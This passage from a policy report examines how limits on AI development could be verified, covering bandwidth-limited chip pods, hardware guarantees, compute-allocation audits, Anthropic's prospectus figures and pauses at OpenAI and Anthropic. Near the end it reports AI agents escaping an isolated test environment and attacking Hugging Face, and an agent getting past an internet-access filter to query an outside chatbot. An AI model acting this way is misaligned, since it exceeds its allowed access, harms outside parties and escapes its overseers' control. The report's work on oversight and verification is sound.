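The limit would also interfere with normal services. Loading the trillion-weight model into a pod would take 185 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that allows a fast connection occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. A company might try to use these connections to exchange gradients between pods, but at about six seconds per step, each pod would have to train alone for almost 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the experiment. Pictures and video may need too much bandwidth, so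 a company would have to serve them from separate pods under closer supervision. Inspectors would need to check the wiring and look for hidden transmitters, but they wouldn't need to see any code. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that this system would be feasible in less than two years, mostly with existing technology. They did not build or test a pod, so their case rests on calculations and published results from related experiments.

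The most serious weakness is that the limit would not stop rollouts from leaving a pod, because they are sent as text. A pod generating 1,000 tokens per second for every 16 chips needs only 0.14 megabits per second to send them. If all 100,000 chips in the example cluster generated text at that rate, they would produce about 49 trillion tokens in 90 days, more than three times the amount used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

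Reinforcement learning also requires the pods to receive new weights. With a fast connection every 48 hours, the rollouts would come from a model up to two days old, which might make the training less efficient. Generating synthetic data and teacher answers doesn't require new weights. Scher and Thiergart recognise that limits on connections would do little if generating training data became the main cost of development.

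Some training could also happen inside a single pod. At the speed and utilisation used earlier, 128 chips can supply 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, about a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. That is too little for a frontier model but plenty for many kinds of fine-tuning. Pods are therefore a good way to exclude large pre-training runs, but they would not reliably enforce a rule against all development. Inference-only chips have the same weakness, and owners could probably adapt some current ones for training.

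### Guarantees attached to the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, could support either route. The added processor in Petrie and colleagues' tamper-proof enclosure, described earlier, can read the data and instructions that pass into and out of an AI chip. It can also sign statements about the chip's work with a secret key, which a separate system erases if someone tries to open the enclosure.

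The processors on different chips can combine their records. An owner could then prove that a group of chips had never trained a model above a compute threshold, without revealing the exact amount used. The processors could also enforce a rule by blocking large jobs that lacked a licence. To keep the rules and security software up to date, they could stop a chip from working unless it received regular updates, for example every three months.

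It is still undecided how the processor would recognise prohibited work. One option is to allow only approved programs, such as the code for running a particular model on a particular type of server. Another is to compare snapshots of the chip's memory with the registry. A list of approved programs could exclude training altogether, but it would not exclude rollouts, and the regulator would have to approve new software whenever the company improved its service.

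Signed records could make it much harder to leave out a job. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip store a count of the signed certificates it has issued, so that an inspector would notice if the owner discarded one. If each certificate also recorded the chip-hours used, the inspector could add them up and compare the sum with the chip's total running time.

The hardware is the difficult part. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that FlexHEGs would take two to five years to develop, although a version that fits beside existing chips might take less than two. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but expected early ones to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Everyone involved would also have to trust the factories. A 2026 survey of chip manufacturing, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, found that no single technique gives enough assurance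 against a highly capable attacker, who might add a hidden flaw that nobody could repair after delivery.

### States and domestic regulators

| Mechanism | What it can establish | What the owner exposes | Main cost | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The owner has not changed its records | Hashes | Storing detailed records | Possible with existing tools |
| Re-running training | Declared training produces the declared result | Weights, code and data, to a trusted cluster | The trusted cluster and repeated training | Partial methods; some ways to cheat remain |
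| Recomputing answers | Sampled text came from the declared model | Weights and conversations, to a trusted cluster | The trusted cluster; little computation | Public code and measured results; hardware pilot under way |
| Network taps | Sampled traffic matches the declared work | Hashes, then sampled data to a trusted facility | Storage and physical inspection | Design and software simulation; hardware pilot under way |
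| Slow connections between pods | The chips could not share a large pre-training run | Wiring and physical access | Slow loading; problems with images and video | Mostly existing parts; limits based on calculations |
| FlexHEG | A claim that the added processor can check | The claim itself | New hardware and a secure supply chain | Major technical problems unsolved |

Two rival states would probably start with the pods, because their inspectors can look at cables and switches without learning how a model works, and neither side has to trust the other's chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a common objection to a verified slowdown, that countries would refuse any measures that might leak trade secrets. The pods avoid much of this problem. Network taps with optical splitters could also work in principle, but the follow-up checks need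 a facility that both governments trust with weights and customer data. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using taps to control what can leave that facility, so neither side has to trust its processors.

FlexHEGs might eventually suit states even better, because they could verify a detailed claim while revealing almost nothing else. But relying on early versions would be a serious risk for a government. A state might be willing to spend more on defeating the system than it spent on the original training, and it would have much more expertise than an ordinary company.

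A domestic regulator can use the law to make up for weaker technology. It can require registries, punish false entries, interview engineers, protect whistleblowers and appoint auditors to examine a company's accounts. With these powers, it could start by recomputing sampled answers on a secure cluster, then add re-runs of training as the methods improve. Scher and Thiergart point out that reading the code requires no new technology, although it raises an obvious secrecy problem.

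Access to code and records matters even more if the rule covers rollouts. A domestic inspector can ask which program graded a model's answers and whether a training job later used those answers. A foreign inspector who sees only hashes and network cables could confirm that a pod sent out a few hundred gigabytes of text, but would not know whether the text went to customers or was used to train the next model.

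## Accounts of a whole company's compute and how to audit them

To answer questions like these for every job, an inspector would need a record of what each of the company's chips was doing and why. The scheme by Dean and Larsen mentioned earlier, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), would provide one. The company would log, classify and publish its uses of compute, and an outside auditor would check the published totals.

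Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs an account of the whole company's compute, because otherwise the company could do the prohibited work on chips that nobody checks. By this argument, even a rule about large training runs would need a record of more than those runs. Similarly, if a rule made companies wait before using a new model for their own research, an auditor would have to know about all of a company's internal jobs to confirm that none was running that model. Lifland rates his confidence in the argument as medium. He thanks Larsen for feedback, and both proposals appeared on the AI Futures Project's blog, so they count as one group's view.

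### From the job log to the published account

Dean and Larsen begin with a database with an entry for every job. Each entry gives the chip type, the time window and the chip-hours used. The other details depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | Who ran it | Other details | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Named owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
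| External inference | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens and, in most cases, the transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | Model, tokens and, in most cases, the transcript | Whether it feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Named owner | Model, tokens and, in most cases, the transcript | The work it monitors |

Their sample log lists a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours and a customer session that used less than one. It also lists a misuse classifier that read 41 million tokens, the same number as in one of the customer entries. An auditor could easily check for such matches. A company that invented customer traffic to disguise other work would also have to invent the monitoring of that traffic.

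The company then converts its chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-hours. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses peak 8-bit speeds, by which one Nvidia GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s and one Amazon Trainium2 as about 0.66. The research job in the sample log ran on GB200s, so it would come to about 243,000 H100-hours.

The choice of ratio can change the account considerably. Suppose a company uses 100,000 GB200s for research and 100,000 Trainium2s to serve customers. Research takes 50% of the compute if the company counts chips, and 79% by Epoch's ratios. If the company weights chips by the electrical power they need, using Epoch's figures of 2,090 and 871 watts, research takes 71%. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios so that readers can redo the calculation. A regulator could also fix the ratios in advance, so that companies couldn't choose them after seeing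 the results.

Development's share of computation also depends on utilisation. If a company spends 20% of its chip-hours on development at 50% utilisation and 73% on everything else at 20% utilisation, with the rest idle, development accounts for about 41% of the operations its chips perform. A regulator who wants to limit research computation would need utilisation figures for each category as well as chip-hours.

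The next step is to classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable, under the broad definition discussed earlier. Dean and Larsen would do this with a mixture of AI classification and human review. Even unbiased mistakes would distort the totals. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of development compute as something else, and 5% of other compute as development. A company that really used 20% of its compute for development and left 7% idle would report almost 23%, because it has much more non-development compute to mislabel. A company that used 66% would report about 64%. An honest company just below a limit could therefore appear to have broken it. Human reviewers can reduce the problem by starting with the largest jobs, since one 96,000-hour job matters more than thousands of short conversations.

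The company also estimates its idle capacity, which includes downtime, new racks it hasn't started using, and spare machines kept ready for breakdowns. The easy way is to subtract the logged chip-hours from the total available, but any job missing from the log would then be counted as idle. An auditor therefore needs a separate measurement, such as power readings from the machines that are supposed to be off.

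Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the account every two weeks, with an explanation of the method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate. Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in that category, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9^30). At 2%, the chance would be 45%, although regular sampling would make it hard to keep such projects out of the reports for long. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from a description the company wrote.

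False reports should also carry a penalty. Dean and Larsen would first put the account in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then move it to financial disclosures or to a regulation with stronger penalties. Neither safety frameworks nor financial disclosures guarantee a useful account. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and concludes that a company may file one document to satisfy the law and follow another. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 reports about AI that American companies had filed for investors. Around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Companies would have less room to do this in a compute account if the law fixed the categories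 and required a figure for each.

### The illustrative account

Dean and Larsen give two invented accounts, one for a company developing at full speed and one for a company that has moved most of its compute to other uses.

| Use of compute | Full speed | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, later trained on | 2% | 1% (implied) |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
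| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Capabilities total** | **66%** | **20%** |

The capabilities total for the first company is 66%, which combines the 64% spent on research and development with the 2% spent on customer service that later supplied training data. The 2% has to be added to the 19% listed for customer service, making 21%, because the other five shares add up to only 98%. Dean and Larsen's definition of the 2% as part of customer service, however, suggests that the 19% already includes it. A description of the same chart gives the figure as 2% "of it", meaning of the compute for serving customers, but that would be only 0.4% of the company's compute and would not produce a total of 66%.

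For the second company, the five shares add up to 99%, and the capabilities total is one point higher than the research and development share. Both figures fit a trained-on share of 1%, although rounding could also explain the difference. To avoid this ambiguity, a published account with real consequences would need to show customer service as one total and then state how much of it the company trained on.

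The accounts also have no separate line for internal inference, although Dean and Larsen define it as a separate category. It is presumably split between the two research lines. A separate figure would help an inspector whose sensors can't tell internal inference from inference for customers. If the accounts listed 15% for internal inference, for example, the inspector would know how much of the inference on the company's chips was supposed to be for paying customers.

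### Entries that are hard to record

Coding agents complicate the log because they can start other jobs. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a customer service is slow. The agent uses 45 chip-hours and launches ten experiments of 1,000 chip-hours each, some of which test a faster way to train models. Every experiment has its own entry, so the total includes all 10,000 chip-hours even if the log doesn't link them to the agent. But without that link, an auditor can't trace the experiments to the engineer's request and may have to guess their purpose from the code. This gets harder when agents start other agents and the nearest human instruction is several steps away.

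Agents may also do something different from what the person who started them intended. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test escaped from their isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. A log based on the purpose recorded at the start would have classified all of this as an evaluation, so the log also has to record what the agents did. The agents also ran code on dozens of servers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), and an inventory of OpenAI's chips would not include another company's machines.

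Auditors also have less to check when a customer has zero-data-retention terms, under which the AI company doesn't keep the customer's prompts or the model's replies. The log still records the customer's key, the model and the number of tokens, so an auditor can tell that someone used the model, but not whether the customer was doing AI research or generating training data for the AI company. Payment records can help, since a customer who pays the ordinary price and has no other dealings with the company is unlikely to be working on its behalf. An inspector who wanted to recompute some of the replies would have to take a sample before the company deleted them. Deletion also helps the auditor in one way, because the company can't later train on text it has really deleted.

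Dean and Larsen allow the same exception for internal inference. The privacy argument is much weaker there because the users are the company's own staff and agents. A regulator could require the company to keep all internal transcripts, or limit the exception to jobs that handle a customer's protected data.

Cloud partners own nearly all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI, so an accounting has to settle whether rented chips belong in the developer's account or the cloud provider's. Long-term rentals are fairly easy to include in the developer's account, since the developer decides what the chips do. An auditor could then compare the developer's figures with the cloud provider's own records, which Heim and colleagues wanted to use for verification.

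It is less clear how to treat services that a cloud company runs itself using a developer's models. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these services and counts all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's services and did not pay for the compute. Epoch thinks the way these services are treated could change its estimates of the two companies' compute by around 10–25%. It also points out that a developer may be unable to move the chips that run these services to research.

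Suppose a developer uses 66% of its own fleet for capabilities work, and a partner serves the developer's models on additional chips equal to a quarter of that fleet. If the developer counts the partner's chips in its account, its capabilities share falls to 53% even though its research hasn't changed. An account used to enforce a limit should therefore exclude chips that the developer can't reallocate, and list them separately so that an auditor can check that the partner controls them.

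Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab pose a similar problem because they get their compute from parent companies that also run AI for other purposes, such as recommending advertisements. Epoch tries to exclude that work but says the boundary isn't necessarily clear-cut. If the account covered the whole parent company, the lab's research could look like a very small share of the compute.

Some jobs also have two purposes. Dean and Larsen count mixed safety research as capabilities work, so an auditor doesn't have to estimate how much of it served each purpose. But the rule gives a company no credit for making a mixed project safer or less useful for development unless the project's benefit to capabilities almost disappears. Splitting the compute would be fairer in some cases, but the company's researchers would have to supply the percentages, and an auditor would find them hard to dispute.

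Customer conversations are an exception, because the company can trace which ones it trained on and count only those. If it trains in July on conversations from March, it can either correct an account from about eight reports ago or add the compute to the current one. Correcting the old account gives a more accurate history, but it might put a company over its March limit after the fact. Adding the compute in July makes the limit easier to enforce, because the company can check its remaining allowance before deciding to use the data.

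### How far the figures could be wrong

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. Companies would have a strong reason to misreport once a limit on development depended on the accounts. Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, even under that pressure, but they say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. The 6% is therefore best treated as a goal for a trial in which one team plants false entries in a company's records and auditors try to find them.

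How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 20% for development could really be using 26%, almost a third more. Dean and Larsen model a 15% cap, and the same error would be two-fifths of that cap. For a company that reports 66%, the error would add only about a tenth to the reported figure. If the error is instead 6% of the reported amount, the company that reports 20% could be using at most 21.2%.

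Even a small percentage of a company's compute can be a lot of hardware. Six per cent of Epoch's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, as many as in the three-month training run used as an example throughout. Honest mistakes would partly cancel out, since some would overstate development and others would understate it, but deliberate misreporting would nearly always understate it.

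Dean and Larsen's diagram of the process marks seven possible attacks, five on the logging of jobs and two on the later steps. They single out using compute outside the company and classifying capabilities work as something else, both of which can happen without an outright lie. Staff under pressure to meet a target may interpret the categories generously. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly state that the company isn't doing either, which would make it harder for executives to avoid asking. They expect the requirement to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't publishing false statements.

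Lifland divides the auditor's task into checking that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company claims and checking that the company has no other compute. Different evidence is useful for each part.

To look for missing chips, an auditor can compare the inventory with purchases, cloud contracts and electricity use. Working from outside the company, Epoch estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 as 1.74 million H100-equivalents based on reported power capacity and 1.64 million based on reported spending on cloud services. These estimates are close, but the 90% range for the first runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, which is far too wide to reveal 100,000 missing chips. For the end of 2024, the spending method gave a figure about 30% higher than the power method. An auditor who could see the actual contracts would not have to guess the price per chip-hour or the mix of chips,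 and those guesses cause much of the uncertainty.

If a company lists its chips but leaves out some of their jobs, the missing work will appear as idle time or inflate another entry. Power readings, network taps and signed records from the chips could help expose it. These methods are less useful when the company runs work elsewhere, for example by using another developer's public model for its own AI research, as Lifland points out. A regulator that received detailed records from both companies could match them, but either company's auditor might see only one set.

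Mislabelled work is difficult to audit for a different reason. The job ran on the declared chips and used the declared model, so recomputing it would confirm everything except its purpose. To establish the purpose, the auditor has to read the code or transcripts, find out what happened to the output, and talk to the people involved.

Even accurate accounts would not stop a company from stockpiling training data before a limit starts. The regulator could reduce this by requiring accounts for several months before the limit starts and applying the limit to average use over a longer period.

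The AI Futures Project suggests that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify an allocation if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. This is most convincing for a large research programme, which many engineers would have to know about, and less convincing when coding agents do most of the work. Dean and Larsen also mention internal conspiracies that a company's leaders don't know about, in which case the people who sign the account could honestly deny any wrongdoing.

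### Who could audit the account

| | Financial auditors | Embedded evaluators | State inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Contracts, invoices and equipment records | Internal systems and staff, within limits the company accepts | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| Competence | Good at finding missing assets; less able to judge research | Good at judging research; less used to checking totals | Depends on recruitment and access to compute |
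| Independence | The company usually pays them | They rely on the company for access | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure |
| Liability | Lawsuits and professional penalties for bad audits | Mostly a matter for contracts | Usually little for the inspector; the company can face penalties for lying |

Financial auditors already see sensitive records and have professional standards for testing whether accounts are complete. They could probably establish how many chips a company owns or rents without reading any model code. But judging whether an experiment on data filtering was safety research is outside their normal expertise, so they would need to hire specialists and depend on them for the most disputed part of the account.

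Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in September 2026. Holland & Knight describe the proposal as giving organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, the kind of ongoing access an employee has to systems, training processes and safety practices. An evaluator with that access could ask a researcher why an experiment was running and see whether its results went into the next model, so embedded evaluators are the best placed of the three to find mislabelled work.

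Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the idea of embedded evaluators, but Zvi reports that neither lets them see everything an employee would, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He had earlier described OpenAI's arrangement as "at least some form" of embedded evaluators. An evaluator who can see safety tests but not the training code would have trouble auditing a compute account. Evaluators may also hesitate to publish an unfavourable finding if the company can end the arrangement.

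State inspectors can have legal powers that the others lack, but the bills before the US Congress would give them little information about compute. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. Among other things, it would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer could meet these two requirements without reporting how it divided its chips between customers and research.

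Governments may also lack the expertise to use stronger powers. At an event covered by Broadband Breakfast, the law scholar Kevin Frazier argued that only people with access to large amounts of compute can do the research needed to hold AI companies accountable. METR and Redwood Research, both outside groups, produced the detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. A government could hire such groups as contractors, combining their expertise with its power to demand records.

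None of the three could currently promise that a company had not deceived them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and list compute allocation among the information auditors should receive. The lowest level matches the best current practice. The second requires more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. Only the highest would rule out significant deception, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in auditing, but the conclusion that the top levels are not yet feasible limits what those organisations can claim to offer.

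Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They recommend an overseer modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For compute accounts, that overseer could also assign the auditor and collect the fee from the company, so that the auditor wouldn't have to please the company to get its next contract.

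Liability is less settled. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent role for outside overseers of AI hardware, but leaves open the questions of accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability. The firm helped design such an arrangement and acknowledges its interest in the proposal. Auditors who face no penalty for missing an obvious falsehood have less reason to challenge a company, but if they are liable for every error, few will want to certify an account whose categories experts still dispute. A workable rule could make auditors liable for skipping required checks and the company liable for false records.

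Different groups could check different types of evidence. Financial auditors could confirm the inventory and rental contracts, while embedded evaluators examined what a sample of jobs was for. A state inspector could require the company to give both groups access, and could combine records from different companies. Since accounts would appear every two weeks, most of the matching between logs, invoices and power readings would have to be automatic. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend continuous monitoring alongside periodic detailed reviews, with extra reviews after major changes. If a company suddenly moved 10% of its compute from research to serving customers, for example, an evaluator could check that the customers were real.

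## What companies' figures and pauses show

Companies already keep some of the records such an audit would need, but for investors, managers and safety staff. The most detailed public example is Anthropic's prospectus, a document that a company must file with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to sell shares to the American public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and had amended it three times by 17 November.

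### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Of that, it recorded $2.38 billion as cost of revenue, the accounting line for serving paying customers. These figures come from the filing, while Tom's Hardware estimated how the rest of the spending was divided.

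| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of compute | Origin of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 100% | Filing |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | At most 27% | Filing |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% | What remains after the other two |

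For the first half of 2025, the same method puts training, research and internal use at about half of Anthropic's compute budget. That share grew to two-thirds in a year when revenue rose fourteenfold, so serving customers is far from the main use of the budget.

The 66% includes whatever Anthropic spent on training misuse classifiers, preparing security updates and running coding agents that repair the service, all of which could count as maintenance, so it does not measure development compute. Some of the $2.38 billion may also be development spending, if Anthropic later trained on the conversations it paid for. Dean and Larsen's invented company also used 66% of its compute for capabilities work, but that figure is a share of chip-hours that someone had classified by purpose, so a regulator can learn nothing from its similarity to Anthropic's.

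Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving. Because it runs its compute as a single pool, it has to choose a rule for this, and reasonable rules can give different answers. Suppose customers need 100 chips during the day and 40 at night, for an average of 70, and researchers use the other 60 at night. A company that assigns costs by chip use would assign 70% to serving. If it reasons instead that it had to rent all 100 chips to meet daytime demand, it could assign 100% to serving and treat the night-time research as free.

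Dollars are a poor measure of compute when prices vary. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, more than in the previous six months combined, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. But about $5 billion of that went on the more expensive capacity that Anthropic rents at short notice, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

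Suppose the whole bill is for chip rental, short-term chip-hours cost twice as much as the others, and customers used exactly half of all chip-hours. Serving would make up 37% of the bill if Anthropic assigned the cheap hours to customers, and 63% if it assigned them the expensive hours first, although the chips would have done the same work in both cases.

Anthropic's compute expense also includes idle chips. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying it recognises the expense "as compute becomes available to us", and many of Anthropic's contracts require a minimum payment regardless of use. So if Anthropic had stopped all training for a month, its compute expense would have stayed much the same.

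Investors can rely on some of these figures more than on an ordinary company announcement, because a company that misleads them in a prospectus risks lawsuits. But the covers of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carry the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. American rules require an audit of a company's annual accounts but not of its half-year ones. In any case, an auditor would check whether Anthropic had followed accounting rules, which don't cover whether a computing job helped to build a successor.

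### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the best figures for it are estimates and leaks. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and about $2 billion on inference. Research and development was therefore roughly 70% of the total, close to Anthropic's share in 2026.

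Epoch then estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models accounted for a minority of the $5 billion. The rest of the research compute went to experiments, derisking runs and models that OpenAI did not release. A restriction on only the final runs would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. Epoch's split relies on reported spending and on rough guesses about how many chips each run used, but the final runs' share is small enough that moderate errors would not make it a majority.

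*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. About 81% of its cost of revenue, and close to half of all its costs, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. An auditor looking for missing chips could compare that payment with Microsoft's records. The payment would be much less useful for classifying work as upkeep or development, because it doesn't show what OpenAI used the chips for.

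### How accountants separate upkeep from new functions

For decades, accountants have had to distinguish maintaining software from improving it. The American rules on internal-use software, Subtopic 350-40 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) codification, cover programs that a company runs itself. These normally include online services whose customers never receive a copy of the software.

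Under these rules, a company records maintenance as an expense in the period when it does the work. If an upgrade will probably enable the software to perform tasks it could not perform before, the company capitalises the qualifying costs, which means it records them as an asset and spreads them over the years in which it expects to use the software. If it can't separate its internal costs for maintenance from those for minor upgrades at a reasonable cost, it records all of them as expenses immediately.

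The test of additional functionality works well enough for a payroll program that gains the ability to file tax returns. It is harder to apply to a language model, which usually gets better at a task gradually. The small model described earlier could already solve some school mathematics problems before extra training made it much better at them. An accountant could therefore say that it gained no new function, but a regulator who cared about capability would want to count the extra training.

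Efficiency work causes a similar disagreement. Halving the compute needed to generate text adds no functionality, but it doubles the rollouts a company can produce with the same compute.

The two systems also treat doubtful cases in opposite ways. An accountant who can't separate maintenance from small upgrades counts both as maintenance, because overstating a company's assets hurts investors more than understating them. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful work as development, because they worry more about companies evading a limit.

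Capitalised costs are therefore a poor guide to a company's development compute. Another accounting rule makes companies expense most research and development immediately, as they do maintenance. In 2025 FASB revised the software rules, effective for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027. A company will start to capitalise costs once its management has committed the money and the project will probably succeed, but not while there is significant uncertainty about novel or unproven features. Frontier training runs are the most obvious kind of development, but they are so novel and uncertain that they are among the least likely to appear as an asset.

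Anthropic puts model development under research and development, separately from the cost of serving customers. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance staff, questions in *Anthropic's S-1* whether that separation reflects how the business works. Anthropic disclosed that models released from April to September brought in more than 80% of its revenue from July to September. Anthropic has to keep replacing its models to keep its customers, whereas ordinary software companies can sell a product for years after they build it.

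OnlyCFO therefore tried moving half of the research and development spending into the cost of revenue, which lowered Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service) from about 85% to 55.5%. The newsletter calls the choice of half arbitrary. But the argument for the move, that building the next model is part of the upkeep of the business, is sound for an investor. A company could make the same argument to a regulator and truthfully say that it trains successors to maintain its service.

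A cost ledger is still useful for finding chips and checking totals. To classify compute by purpose, a company would also have to record what each job was for and what happened to its output, and its accountants have no reason to ask for that information.

### One week of research at Anthropic

Anthropic has published one measurement of what its compute was used for. In its post on measurements for understanding the pace of AI development, it assigned 6% of the AI research compute it used between 13 and 20 July 2026 to safety and 12% to work that AI led. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied on its own models to rate how far AI was leading the work.

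Both figures are shares of research compute, so they exclude the compute that served customers. The two categories can also overlap, since an AI agent can lead a safety experiment, so adding them to get 18% could count some compute twice. The first figure also doesn't imply that the other 94% went to capabilities, because work on infrastructure, product features or repairs might be neither safety research nor a step towards a successor.

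The safety figure is easier to interpret alongside the prospectus. If research compute made up all of the 66% that Tom's Hardware estimated, 6% of it would be about 4% of Anthropic's total, a little below the 5% that the AI Futures Project would set as the initial minimum for safety research. The comparison is rough because one figure covers a week of compute and the other covers six months of spending. Anthropic could reach 5% by relabelling a few mixed projects as safety, since it would need to move less than 2% of its research compute into that category.

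The figure for AI-led work depends on whether the company counts the compute used by the training run or only by the agent that chose its settings, since a little inference can direct a lot of training. Anthropic plans to rely more on such work. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI.

The measurement still shows that a frontier company can sort at least part of its compute by purpose. But it covers only one week, chosen by the company, and an outsider would need the underlying job records to repeat the classification. The natural next step would be for an auditor to classify the same jobs without seeing Anthropic's labels and publish how often the two sets of labels differed.

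### Three pauses

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. These pauses were partial tests of a restriction on development, because the companies had to decide what to stop, tell their staff which work the pause covered and keep their businesses running.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause appears to have covered one training method used for one purpose. It would not have covered pre-training, synthetic data generation or experimental reinforcement learning.

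Delaying a planned run doesn't necessarily reduce development compute either, because the company can use the chips reserved for that run for other experiments until it begins. The pause also did not prevent OpenAI from releasing a successor to its earlier models within weeks, as it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September.

Anthropic chose what to pause according to risk. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network, in which a model practises tasks. Dividing work by risk does not separate maintenance from development, though it was sensible for a company worried about what its agents might do during training. A low-risk environment for mathematics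 problems may do more for the next model than a high-risk one. The halted evaluations mostly tested what Anthropic's models could do, and many definitions would exempt them.

Customers could still use Claude during the pause. According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion. The company also released two new models in September, though much of their training had probably finished before the pause. The revenue figure is good evidence that a company can stop a selected kind of training without closing its service, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the company had to stop all development.

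The third pause was the broadest. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. A model uses tools when it runs programs, searches the web or operates other software.

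This was the only one of the three boundaries to mention inference, so it could cover rollouts and internal coding agents that a ban on weight updates would miss. But the sentence is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI promised to stop all training of those models. If it applies to all three activities, OpenAI could have continued pre-training, which needs no tools. The Associated Press and other news organisations reported a pause in training. Engineers deciding which jobs to stop, and anyone checking them, would have needed a more precise rule.

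The sentence also leaves unclear what customers could do. Read literally, it might include customers' own coding agents if they ran on one of OpenAI's most capable models. Under either reading, the pause did not cover less capable models, so OpenAI could have used them to generate training data or write code for the next training run.

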